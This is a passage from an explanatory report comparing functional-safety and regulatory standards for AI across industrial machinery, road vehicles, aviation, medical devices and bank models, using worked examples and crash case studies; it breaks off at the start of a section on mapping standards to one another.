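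Even unlimited testing would miss some problems, because tests can only check a system against the requirements its designers thought to specify. If nobody specified that a valve must open during a power cut, the valve could pass every test and still stay shut when the power fails. Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems. According to the IEC's summary, the main cause was the specification in 44% of them, and design and implementation in another 15%.

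Standards therefore combine several kinds of evidence. For hardware, engineers can calculate a failure rate from the known rates of the parts and add a backup to reduce it. Two valves that each fail 1 time in 100 would both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. But if 5% of failures have a cause that affects both valves, such as dirt in the pipe, both would fail about 1 time in 1,700.

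Software does not wear out, and every copy has the same mistakes. IEC 61508 mainly prescribes software development methods: writing precise requirements, tracing each one to the code, reviewing the design and testing thoroughly, with more rigour at higher safety integrity levels. Critics have long objected that following good methods does not prove a particular failure rate. Defenders usually reply that the methods at least address mistakes in specification and design, which are the causes investigators keep finding.

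### Why neural networks fit badly

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, explains why the usual safety methods do not work well on a neural network such as one that stops a warehouse robot when its camera detects a person.

Nobody can write a full specification of what a person looks like, so training images take its place. The network cannot learn what the images leave out. For example, it may not recognise a worker carrying a large box if no image shows one. An inspector cannot find such a gap by reading the requirements, because they were never fully written down.

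In ordinary software, a programmer can add a rule for workers carrying boxes and test that rule separately. To make a neural network handle the same case, engineers add training images, which may also change how it responds to everyone else. A standard measure of a test's thoroughness is how many lines of code it runs, but this reveals little about a neural network because the same lines run for every camera image.

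The network can also fail while the camera, chip and software all work as designed, and the robot may then drive into the worker. If the warehouse later installs new lighting or a different camera, the network could get worse even though nobody has changed it. The report calls this data drift.

A second network may be a poor backup because two networks trained on the same images can miss the same worker, just as dirt can block both valves. Mathematical proof is a possible alternative to testing, but it works best on small networks. In 2017, researchers proved some properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones that used 45 networks with 300 artificial neurons each. Modern image models are far larger. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report funded by the US National Science Foundation, concluded that formal verification has serious scaling problems and is hard to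 apply to properties that have no mathematical form, such as "this is a person".

A table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats this entry as a broader restriction on AI, and finds similar restrictions in standards for trains, process plants and machinery. The reasons the paper gives for the restriction, such as the need for predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify, apply equally to the robot's network.

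### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a way to decide how much an AI component matters to safety and how well existing methods can handle it. The usage level describes the component's role. The examples in the table are for the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | Decides when to stop for a person |
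| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no decisions | Looks for signs that a sensor is failing |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make decisions | Generates the stopping rules |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that makes no decisions | Helps to design a sensor check |
| C | Has only an indirect effect on the safety function | Plans routes away from people, so the robot needs to stop less often |
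| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Reads parcel labels on a separate computer |

The technology class describes the methods available for reducing risk. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, such as checks on the training data. No known set of methods would reduce the risk of Class III technology enough, so the scheme allows it only at level D. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software library that runs the robot's network may be Class I, while the network itself is Class II or III.

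The most useful advice in TR 5469 may be to put a conventional safety function around the AI. The robot could have a laser scanner that cuts the power when anything comes within a metre, regardless of the network's output. Engineers already know how to build such a scanner to a given SIL. The robot will sometimes stop for a parcel, but a mistake by the network is much less likely to injure someone.

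*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies this idea. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators, while a separate emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic. The designers classify the AI as level D. That is reasonable for the shutdown, but an operator could also stay near a leak because of a reassuring forecast. People who supervise AI can add risks too. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice ice on the road and so takes over from an automated car that is driving cautiously.

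A conventional backup works best where stopping is safe, as with a warehouse robot that can cut its power instantly. A car on a motorway cannot safely do so, and an aircraft has to keep flying.

### The wait for TS 22440

TR 5469 contains no requirements because it is a technical report, but its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain them. According to DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI used to develop safety functions. The third part gives examples.

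The series was still unfinished in autumn 2026. The comment period on a draft of the third part closed on 11 April, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, an entry in the catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards body. The hydrogen paper still described the series as a committee draft in October. exida, a functional-safety consultancy, says the work has taken longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods are good enough or whether essential ones have yet to be found.

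The delay matters more because a third edition of IEC 61508 is almost ready. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers Class I algorithms, but Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III algorithms, although engineers could still assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs them. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the software part will have a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems.

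Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, which did not yet list the edition as published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, it will refer engineers who want to use a neural network to an unpublished document.

Some engineers would rather keep AI out of safety functions. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, argues in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. But he thinks they might one day have to explain why they did not use AI that could have prevented the accident. He also wants AI developers to adopt ordinary safety management, because some of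 them feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour".

### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO 26262 replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, probability of exposure and controllability.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
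| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Very rare situation | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival likely | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | | More than 10% of driving time | |

The standard uses a table to convert the ratings into a level, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only normal quality management.

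For example, a delivery van with automatic braking drives on city streets at up to 30 km/h. A fault makes it brake hard for no reason while a cyclist is close behind. The cyclist could be severely injured (severity S2). The engineers estimate that a cyclist is close behind for about 5% of driving time (exposure E3), and that most cyclists could not stop in time (controllability C3). The three ratings add up to 8, so the hazard is ASIL B.

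If the company later lets the van use motorways without changing its software, the same fault could cause a lorry to hit it from behind at 90 km/h. The crash could kill someone (S3), traffic is close behind for much of the time (E4), and most drivers could not avoid the crash (C3). The total rises to 10, which is ASIL D.

The engineers then write a safety goal that the van must not brake hard without an obstacle. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the hazard's ASIL applies to the goal and to every requirement derived from it. For software, the level determines which working methods the standard recommends, and how strongly. For hardware, ASIL D has a target of less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours.

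Two careful teams can still rate the same hazard differently. If one team estimated that cyclists were close behind only half a percent of the time, the exposure rating would fall to 2 and the hazard to ASIL A. A company might be tempted to choose the lower estimate because a lower ASIL costs less to meet, which is one reason ISO 26262 requires the analysis to be reviewed by someone who did not write it.

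*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes ISO 26262 as the only safety standard its authors knew of that allows AI, simply because the standard does not mention AI. This permission is weak because the recommended methods assume software that engineers can read and trace to requirements. A carmaker that uses a neural network therefore has to work out for itself what would count as equivalent.

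### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults, such as a camera failure that leads a vehicle to hit someone. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but does not perform well enough, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. It would apply if the camera worked but low sun kept the neural network from detecting a pedestrian. Engineers call the subject of ISO 21448 "safety of the intended functionality".

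The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. If the engineers know that low sun is a problem, they can add radar, slow the van at dusk or keep it off certain streets, and then test whether the change worked. Hazards that nobody has thought of are harder to find. Engineers look for them by driving in varied conditions, generating unusual situations in simulation and watching what happens after launch. They can never show that they have found every hazard, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

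AI developers rarely search for unknown hazards in this way. Of the 210 sets of tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 checked only for well-understood risks, and two looked for entirely unforeseen ones.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why automated driving needed a safety standard. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Once the software detected the danger, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless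 braking.

No part of the car had broken. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road, and it also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers. An analysis of the kind ISO 21448 requires would have had to consider pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but that standard did not exist yet. Even if it had, it might not have saved Herzberg, because it is voluntary and a company that neglected risk assessment could have ignored it.

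### AI in the vehicle standards

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), extends both vehicle standards to AI. It covers how to write safety requirements for an AI component, how to collect and check its data, and how to argue that the result is safe enough. For the van, engineers would have to specify which people, clothing, weather and lighting the training images should include, and show that the images match.

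A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement than a full standard, and ISO is already reworking this one. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO, IEC and ITU, 2026) lists two projects registered in February 2026, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) also lists documents on robustness, bias, data quality and human control from ISO and IEC's AI committee. Regulators are still deciding how to use such documents. A United Nations group on AI in vehicles includes ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 in its list of references, but its own reference document is unfinished. In mid-2026 the group asked for an extension until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

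### Building a UL 4600 safety case

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design, a test or a number of miles. The company makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. If the delivery van became driverless, part of its safety case might look like this:

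- **Main claim:** The van is acceptably safe on mapped city streets at up to 30 km/h.
- **It sees people in time to stop.** The evidence is track tests with separate results for adults and children, by day and by night, and a study showing that the tests resemble the streets.
- **It stops safely if a sensor fails.** The evidence is a set of trials in which engineers disconnected each sensor in turn.
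- **The company will notice if it is wrong.** The evidence is a record of late braking on the road, a limit on how often it may happen, and a named manager who can withdraw the vans.

The standard lists many topics that the company must address in its safety case or give a reason for leaving out, such as people in unusual clothing, poor maintenance and vandalism. An independent assessor checks that the case is complete and that the evidence supports the claims. After launch, the company must keep comparing the case with what happens on the road. If late braking exceeds the limit in the case, one of the claims is false and the company must find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

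The main criticism is that people who set out to argue that a product is safe tend to find evidence that it is, an objection the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made to safety cases in general. One example is the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, completed in 2005. The next year a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed the danger because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the job as paperwork.

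Defenders reply that this was a badly made safety case, and that UL 4600 requires a search for reasons why each claim might be false. The independent assessor and the monitoring after launch are useful safeguards against wishful thinking. But UL 4600 sets no limit on risk, so an assessor can more easily reject a weak argument than a level of risk the public would not accept.

### Safety cases and crashes on public roads

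Uber published the outline of a safety case in 2019, after the Tempe crash. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, published its own in 2021. Waymo described its approach in 2023. These documents show what the companies intend to prove and leave out most of the evidence, so outsiders can judge the structure of the argument but not whether it succeeds.

Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case for driverless lorries in Texas and began deliveries in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which had built the lorries and was evidently not convinced by the safety case. Aurora said it did not need the observer for safety.

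Waymo has the best public results. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of road. This is good evidence about Waymo's cars in the cities where they ran, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from following a standard, because no comparable company is known to have operated without one.

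A fallback can cause harm, as a crash in San Francisco showed in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet as it did so. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, giving as one reason that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

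Pulling over is normally cautious, but a safety case that listed it as a safe response would also have needed to claim that the car can detect a person underneath it. Investigators can find such gaps after a crash only if the company shares its data. Outsiders had not been able to read a full safety case for the cars involved before either this crash or the one in Tempe.

### Design assurance levels for aircraft

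Aviation uses design assurance levels, from A for the most dangerous failures to E for those with no effect on safety. The table gives the usual limits for large passenger aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
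| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | None | No limit |

By the 3/*n* rule, showing through testing that the level A limit is met would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which regulators do not require. The limits apply to the failure of a whole aircraft function, and nobody assigns a failure rate to its software. Developers instead meet objectives in the software standard DO-178C, 71 at level A and 26 at level D. They have to trace every piece of code to a requirement and show that the tests exercised it.

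The level depends on a judgement about what would happen after a failure, and that judgement can be wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing rated unintended activation of this system in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, two crews facing a confusing mix of alarms were unable to do this, and 346 people died. The software contained no AI and worked as specified.

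### The unfinished standard for machine learning

Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) explained why existing aviation standards do not suit machine learning. The main problem is traceability. A programmer can say which requirement a line of code serves, but nobody can do this for a single number inside a neural network.

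The committee's draft standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the August 2025 draft, the developer draws a boundary around the model and the software that prepares its data, then sets requirements for the performance of that unit and the quality of its data. Normal aviation standards apply outside the boundary.

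The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than level C. A network that helps pilots spot a runway might qualify if the pilots could easily land without it, but one that lands the aircraft by itself would not.

This caution can keep AI out of the functions where it might prevent the most deaths, because failures in those functions could often cause deaths too. The committee defends the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and plans a second edition covering more techniques, including reinforcement learning. Starting with less dangerous functions would also give regulators some experience before they judge the hardest cases.

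The presentation describes a model in service as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. Yet it also says safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. A model that misses 1 runway in 10,000 could be "correct" if its requirement allowed that error rate. Much therefore depends on who sets the threshold and whether the test images resemble the runways pilots will meet.

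ED-324 is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports on its use cases and on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and AI that acts largely by itself, and so far covers the first two. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which would also help connect aviation rules with the EU AI Act.

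The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and which existing approval methods cannot handle. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can, so the delay to ARP6983 also affects its plans.

The first edition also leaves out human factors, such as whether a tired crew would notice that a model was wrong. EUROCAE plans a separate report on them, also due on 31 December 2026. Until then, a developer can meet the draft's objectives for a model without showing how pilots will react when it fails, which Boeing misjudged.

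## Standards for medical AI and for financial models

Standards for medical AI and for financial models both cover mistakes in normal use as well as breakdowns, because a medical device can be worth using even though it will harm some patients, and a bank expects some borrowers to default. But the two industries' standards define harm and proof differently. For a device maker, harm mainly means injury to a patient, and in the United States most AI devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. For an American bank, model risk mainly means financial loss. The bank can usually start using a model without asking a regulator, but examiners may later ask how it checked the model.

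### Weighing risks against benefits

ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, sets out how device makers should manage risk. The table applies the standard's main terms to a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The software misses a collapsed lung |
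| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | The patient waits behind less urgent cases |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment | The patient's heart stops before anyone reads the X-ray |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after control measures | Some patients still wait too long |

To estimate a risk, the manufacturer can separate the chance of a hazardous situation from the chance that it leads to harm. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and the software misses 5% of them. Fifty patients would wait too long. If 1 in 50 such delays caused serious harm, one patient would suffer it.

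As in IEC 61508, design changes come first, such as making the software flag subtler cases. Protective measures, such as an alarm when any X-ray has waited an hour, come before warnings and training.

If a risk is still unacceptable and no further measure is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. Without the software, all 1,000 patients would wait their turn, and at the same rate 20 would suffer serious harm. On these figures, the benefit is much larger than the remaining risk. But the calculation leaves out patients who wait longer because of false alarms, and it assumes that radiologists read flagged X-rays promptly.

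ISO 14971, like the draft European standard EN 18228, leaves each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so how strict those criteria are depends largely on whether a regulator or customer questions them.

### Rules for software and machine learning

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the life cycle of medical software. It assigns software to one of three safety classes, based on the worst harm it could contribute to once safeguards outside the software are in place. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. The lung software would probably be class C.

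Unlike the integrity levels for machines and vehicles, the classes set no target failure rate. Developers must assume that the software will fail, since nobody can reliably calculate how likely that is, and follow stricter methods for the more dangerous classes. All three classes need written requirements and system tests. Classes B and C also need a documented architecture, and class C needs a detailed design for each unit of software. For maintenance, the standard requires developers to assess the effects of each change and keep track of versions.

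These methods give little guidance on training data. AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide from BSI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, helps to address this. It keeps the process in ISO 14971 and suggests what to look for in machine learning, including unrepresentative data, bias, users who trust the output too much, and systems that change as they learn.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model trained on these X-rays can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and so miss the untreated patients who most need help. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) found that one such model performed much worse on patients without drains. A team following AAMI 34971 would have a reason to test those patients separately.

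The FDA's standards database includes ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, which remain voluntary in the United States. The quality standard ISO 13485 is compulsory because FDA regulations have incorporated it since February 2026.

### Agreeing updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for machine learning products, which may improve several times a year through retraining on new data. The FDA can approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. It finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024) and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

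A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned changes, the method for making them and an assessment of their impact. In practice, the process works like this:

1. The manufacturer describes each change it expects to make. The changes should keep the device within its intended use.
2. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks now, before it has any results.
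3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. It submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both.
5. When it later makes a planned change, it follows the agreed method. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases it without a new submission.
6. If the new version fails, or the change is not in the plan, the manufacturer cannot use the plan to release it. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, it may need a new submission.

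Suppose the plan for the lung software allows retraining for two new makes of X-ray machine. For each make, the software must find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a test set of 500 cases, with no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer retrains the model for one make, finds 96% of the cases and meets the limit on false alarms. This update falls inside the plan. (With 500 cases, the true rate could still be about 94%, so a careful plan would say whether the pass mark applies to the measured rate or to the bottom of its margin of error.)

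The manufacturer then wants to offer the software for children, although the FDA authorised it only for adults. Children's chests look different, and the change would add a new group of patients. This change falls outside the plan even if the retrained model scores 99%, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

Most manufacturers do not use these plans yet. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices in one count of 2025 clearances had one. The plans save time, but the FDA does not review the test results before each release, so it relies on the manufacturer to run the agreed tests honestly.

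### How well manufacturers test AI devices

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The latest decision listed was dated 29 June. The FDA authorised 335 of these devices in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. About three-quarters are for radiology. MedTech Dive notes that the list is not exhaustive, because the FDA compiles it from product codes and device summaries. The list also leaves out AI that is not a medical device, such as most software for hospital administration.

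About 97% of the devices authorised by late 2023 went through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can often show equivalence with stored images and need not show that patients live longer or recover faster.

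*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined public summaries for 130 devices. The manufacturers of 126 had reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier, and 93 of the summaries reported no test at more than one site. Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect collapsed lungs at three hospitals, and each model did noticeably worse on patients from hospitals other than the one where it was trained.

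A larger review in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by IntuitionLabs, covered 691 devices. Data from a randomised trial were cited for only 1.6% of them, and effects on patients' health were reported for fewer than 1%. Manufacturers recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly because of software defects.

The most recent study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), linked FDA records up to December 2025 to a trial register and a database of medical papers. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Only three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

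Lunde's title is stronger than the method supports. The search could miss trials in other countries' registers and papers that did not name the product. The true number is therefore probably higher than three, but it would have to be far higher to change the overall conclusion.

Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. For software that measures the size of a heart on a scan, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. But the benefit of the lung software depends on what people do with its output. If radiologists ignored the flags, or stopped worrying about unflagged X-rays, even a very accurate model could fail to help patients. A trial could compare waiting times and serious complications with and without the software.

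Generative AI will make testing harder, since a chatbot that gives medical advice has no fixed list of possible answers. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

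### Model risk in banks

Banks use models to approve loans, detect fraud and decide how much capital to hold. For 15 years, the main American guidance on these models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

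The guidance defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Misuse can be as dangerous as error. For example, a credit model that works well for homeowners may fail if a bank applies it to students.

The central idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's guidance was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get the model changed. Critics need a reason to look for faults, the technical skill to find them and enough influence to have them fixed. The agencies warned against relying on a model's users for this criticism, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

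On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main practices of SR 11-7. A bank might apply them to a new credit-scoring model as follows.

Before a bank uses a model, people independent of the model's developers validate it. They examine the design, data and assumptions, and may compare the model with alternatives. If the bank needs the model urgently, it can start using it before validation is complete, but it should limit the model's use or monitor the model more closely.

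After making loans, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Suppose the model predicted that 300 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 420 did. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 35. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once. The bank would investigate and might recalibrate or replace the model.

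The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, which helps it find risks that nobody would notice by checking one model at a time. For example, if the credit model and four others rely on the same forecast of house prices, one bad forecast could affect all five.

### What changed in 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences covered | Financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
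| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models covered | Any method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods; not generative or agentic AI |
| Force | Supervisory expectations | No enforceable standards |

Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring SR 26-2, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

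The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it was new and changing quickly. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask banks how they use it. In the meantime, the agencies expected banks to choose their own controls for these systems.

In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework follows the White House in calling AI "Super Intelligence", and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may rate a system by what could go wrong, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. The OCC notes that a simple program allowed to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

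State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own AI guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

### Why the customer comes second

Bank supervisors exist largely to stop banks from failing, which also protects depositors and the wider economy. Their guidance on model risk reflects that purpose. It can help customers whose interests match the bank's, such as borrowers whom a bad model would have approved for loans they couldn't afford, but it does much less for people a model wrongly rejects.

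Outcomes analysis is much better at detecting a lending model that is too generous than one that is too strict. The bank sees when approved borrowers default, but it usually can't tell whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because there is no loan to observe. To find out, some lenders approve a small random sample of applicants they would otherwise reject, but this costs money.

Fair-lending law adds duties that lenders owe to applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lending discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, or tell them how to get those reasons. Citing a low score from a model is not enough, so a bank that cannot explain its model may break the law even if the model predicts defaults perfectly.

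A lender can also face a claim for disparate impact, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Traditionally, the person bringing the claim first shows the unequal effect. The lender can then defend the rule as a business necessity, but the claim can still succeed if a less discriminatory rule would serve the lender equally well. If a second credit model predicted defaults just as well but rejected fewer creditworthy older applicants, disparate-impact law could give the lender a strong reason to switch, even though model risk guidance would give it little.

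Federal agencies have been moving away from the disparate impact test. The OCC told examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to drop the test from its lending rules. States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts that its AI lending model had harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate at the applicant's college.

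### Insurance and Singapore

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for reducing the risk of "adverse consumer outcomes". The programme should cover testing for errors and bias, oversight by senior managers, and AI bought from other companies. Regulators can ask to see records of this work.

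The bulletin defines those outcomes narrowly, as decisions that hurt consumers in a way that breaks insurance rules. An insurer that overcharges someone because of a harmless-looking data error might not have caused such an outcome. The bulletin mostly explains how existing laws apply to AI, so its force depends on those laws.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines in November 2025 for all the financial institutions it supervises. Like American banks, these institutions would keep an inventory of their systems and check the most important ones most thoroughly. But the proposal extends these model risk management methods to generative AI and agents. It also covers customers' interests, listing fairness among the subjects that institutions should control.

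### Devices and bank models compared

| | AI medical devices in the US | Bank models in the US |
|---|---|---|
| What does the regulator assess? | One device for a stated use | How a bank manages its models, separately and together |
| When? | Usually before sale, with reporting and inspections afterwards | Mostly during examinations, once models are in use |
| What happens after an update? | A significant change needs a new submission unless an agreed plan covers it | The bank decides how much validation to repeat |
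| Who has to prove what? | The manufacturer shows equivalence, or safety and effectiveness | The bank justifies its controls to examiners, who need a legal violation or unsafe practice to take formal action |

The medical system gives the regulator more power at the start. If the evidence for a device is weak, the FDA can keep it off the market before it harms anyone. A bank examiner may not see a model until the bank has used it to make decisions about thousands of customers. But the bank can correct a model as soon as its predictions go wrong, while a device maker may have to wait for permission to make a useful change.

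Change control plans make the oversight of medical AI more like that of financial models. Under a plan, a device maker tests and releases a retrained model itself, much as a bank does, but the FDA has already agreed to the tests and pass marks. Bank supervisors could ask for a similar commitment on high-risk credit models, which would make it harder for a bank to choose a lenient test after seeing the results. Supervisors would need many more technical staff to review the plans.

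Hospitals could also adopt a practice from banking. FDA authorisation covers a device at any hospital that uses it for its intended purpose, but Wu and colleagues' lung models did worse outside the hospitals where they were trained. Under SR 26-2, a bank that buys a model should check that it works for the bank's own purposes, even if the seller keeps the code secret. A hospital could do the same by running the lung software on several hundred of its own past X-rays before letting it reorder the queue.

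## Mapping one standard onto another

A company that sells one AI system worldwide may have to deal with ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. Their requirements overlap, so the company can use a crosswalk table to see which parts of one document it has already covered by following another. The table's reliability depends on how it was made.

The most useful official advice comes from NIST's cybersecurity staff. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out a method for mapping security and privacy documents to one another, and they expect it to work for other subjects too.

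### Splitting, matching and labelling

A careful mapper works through five steps:

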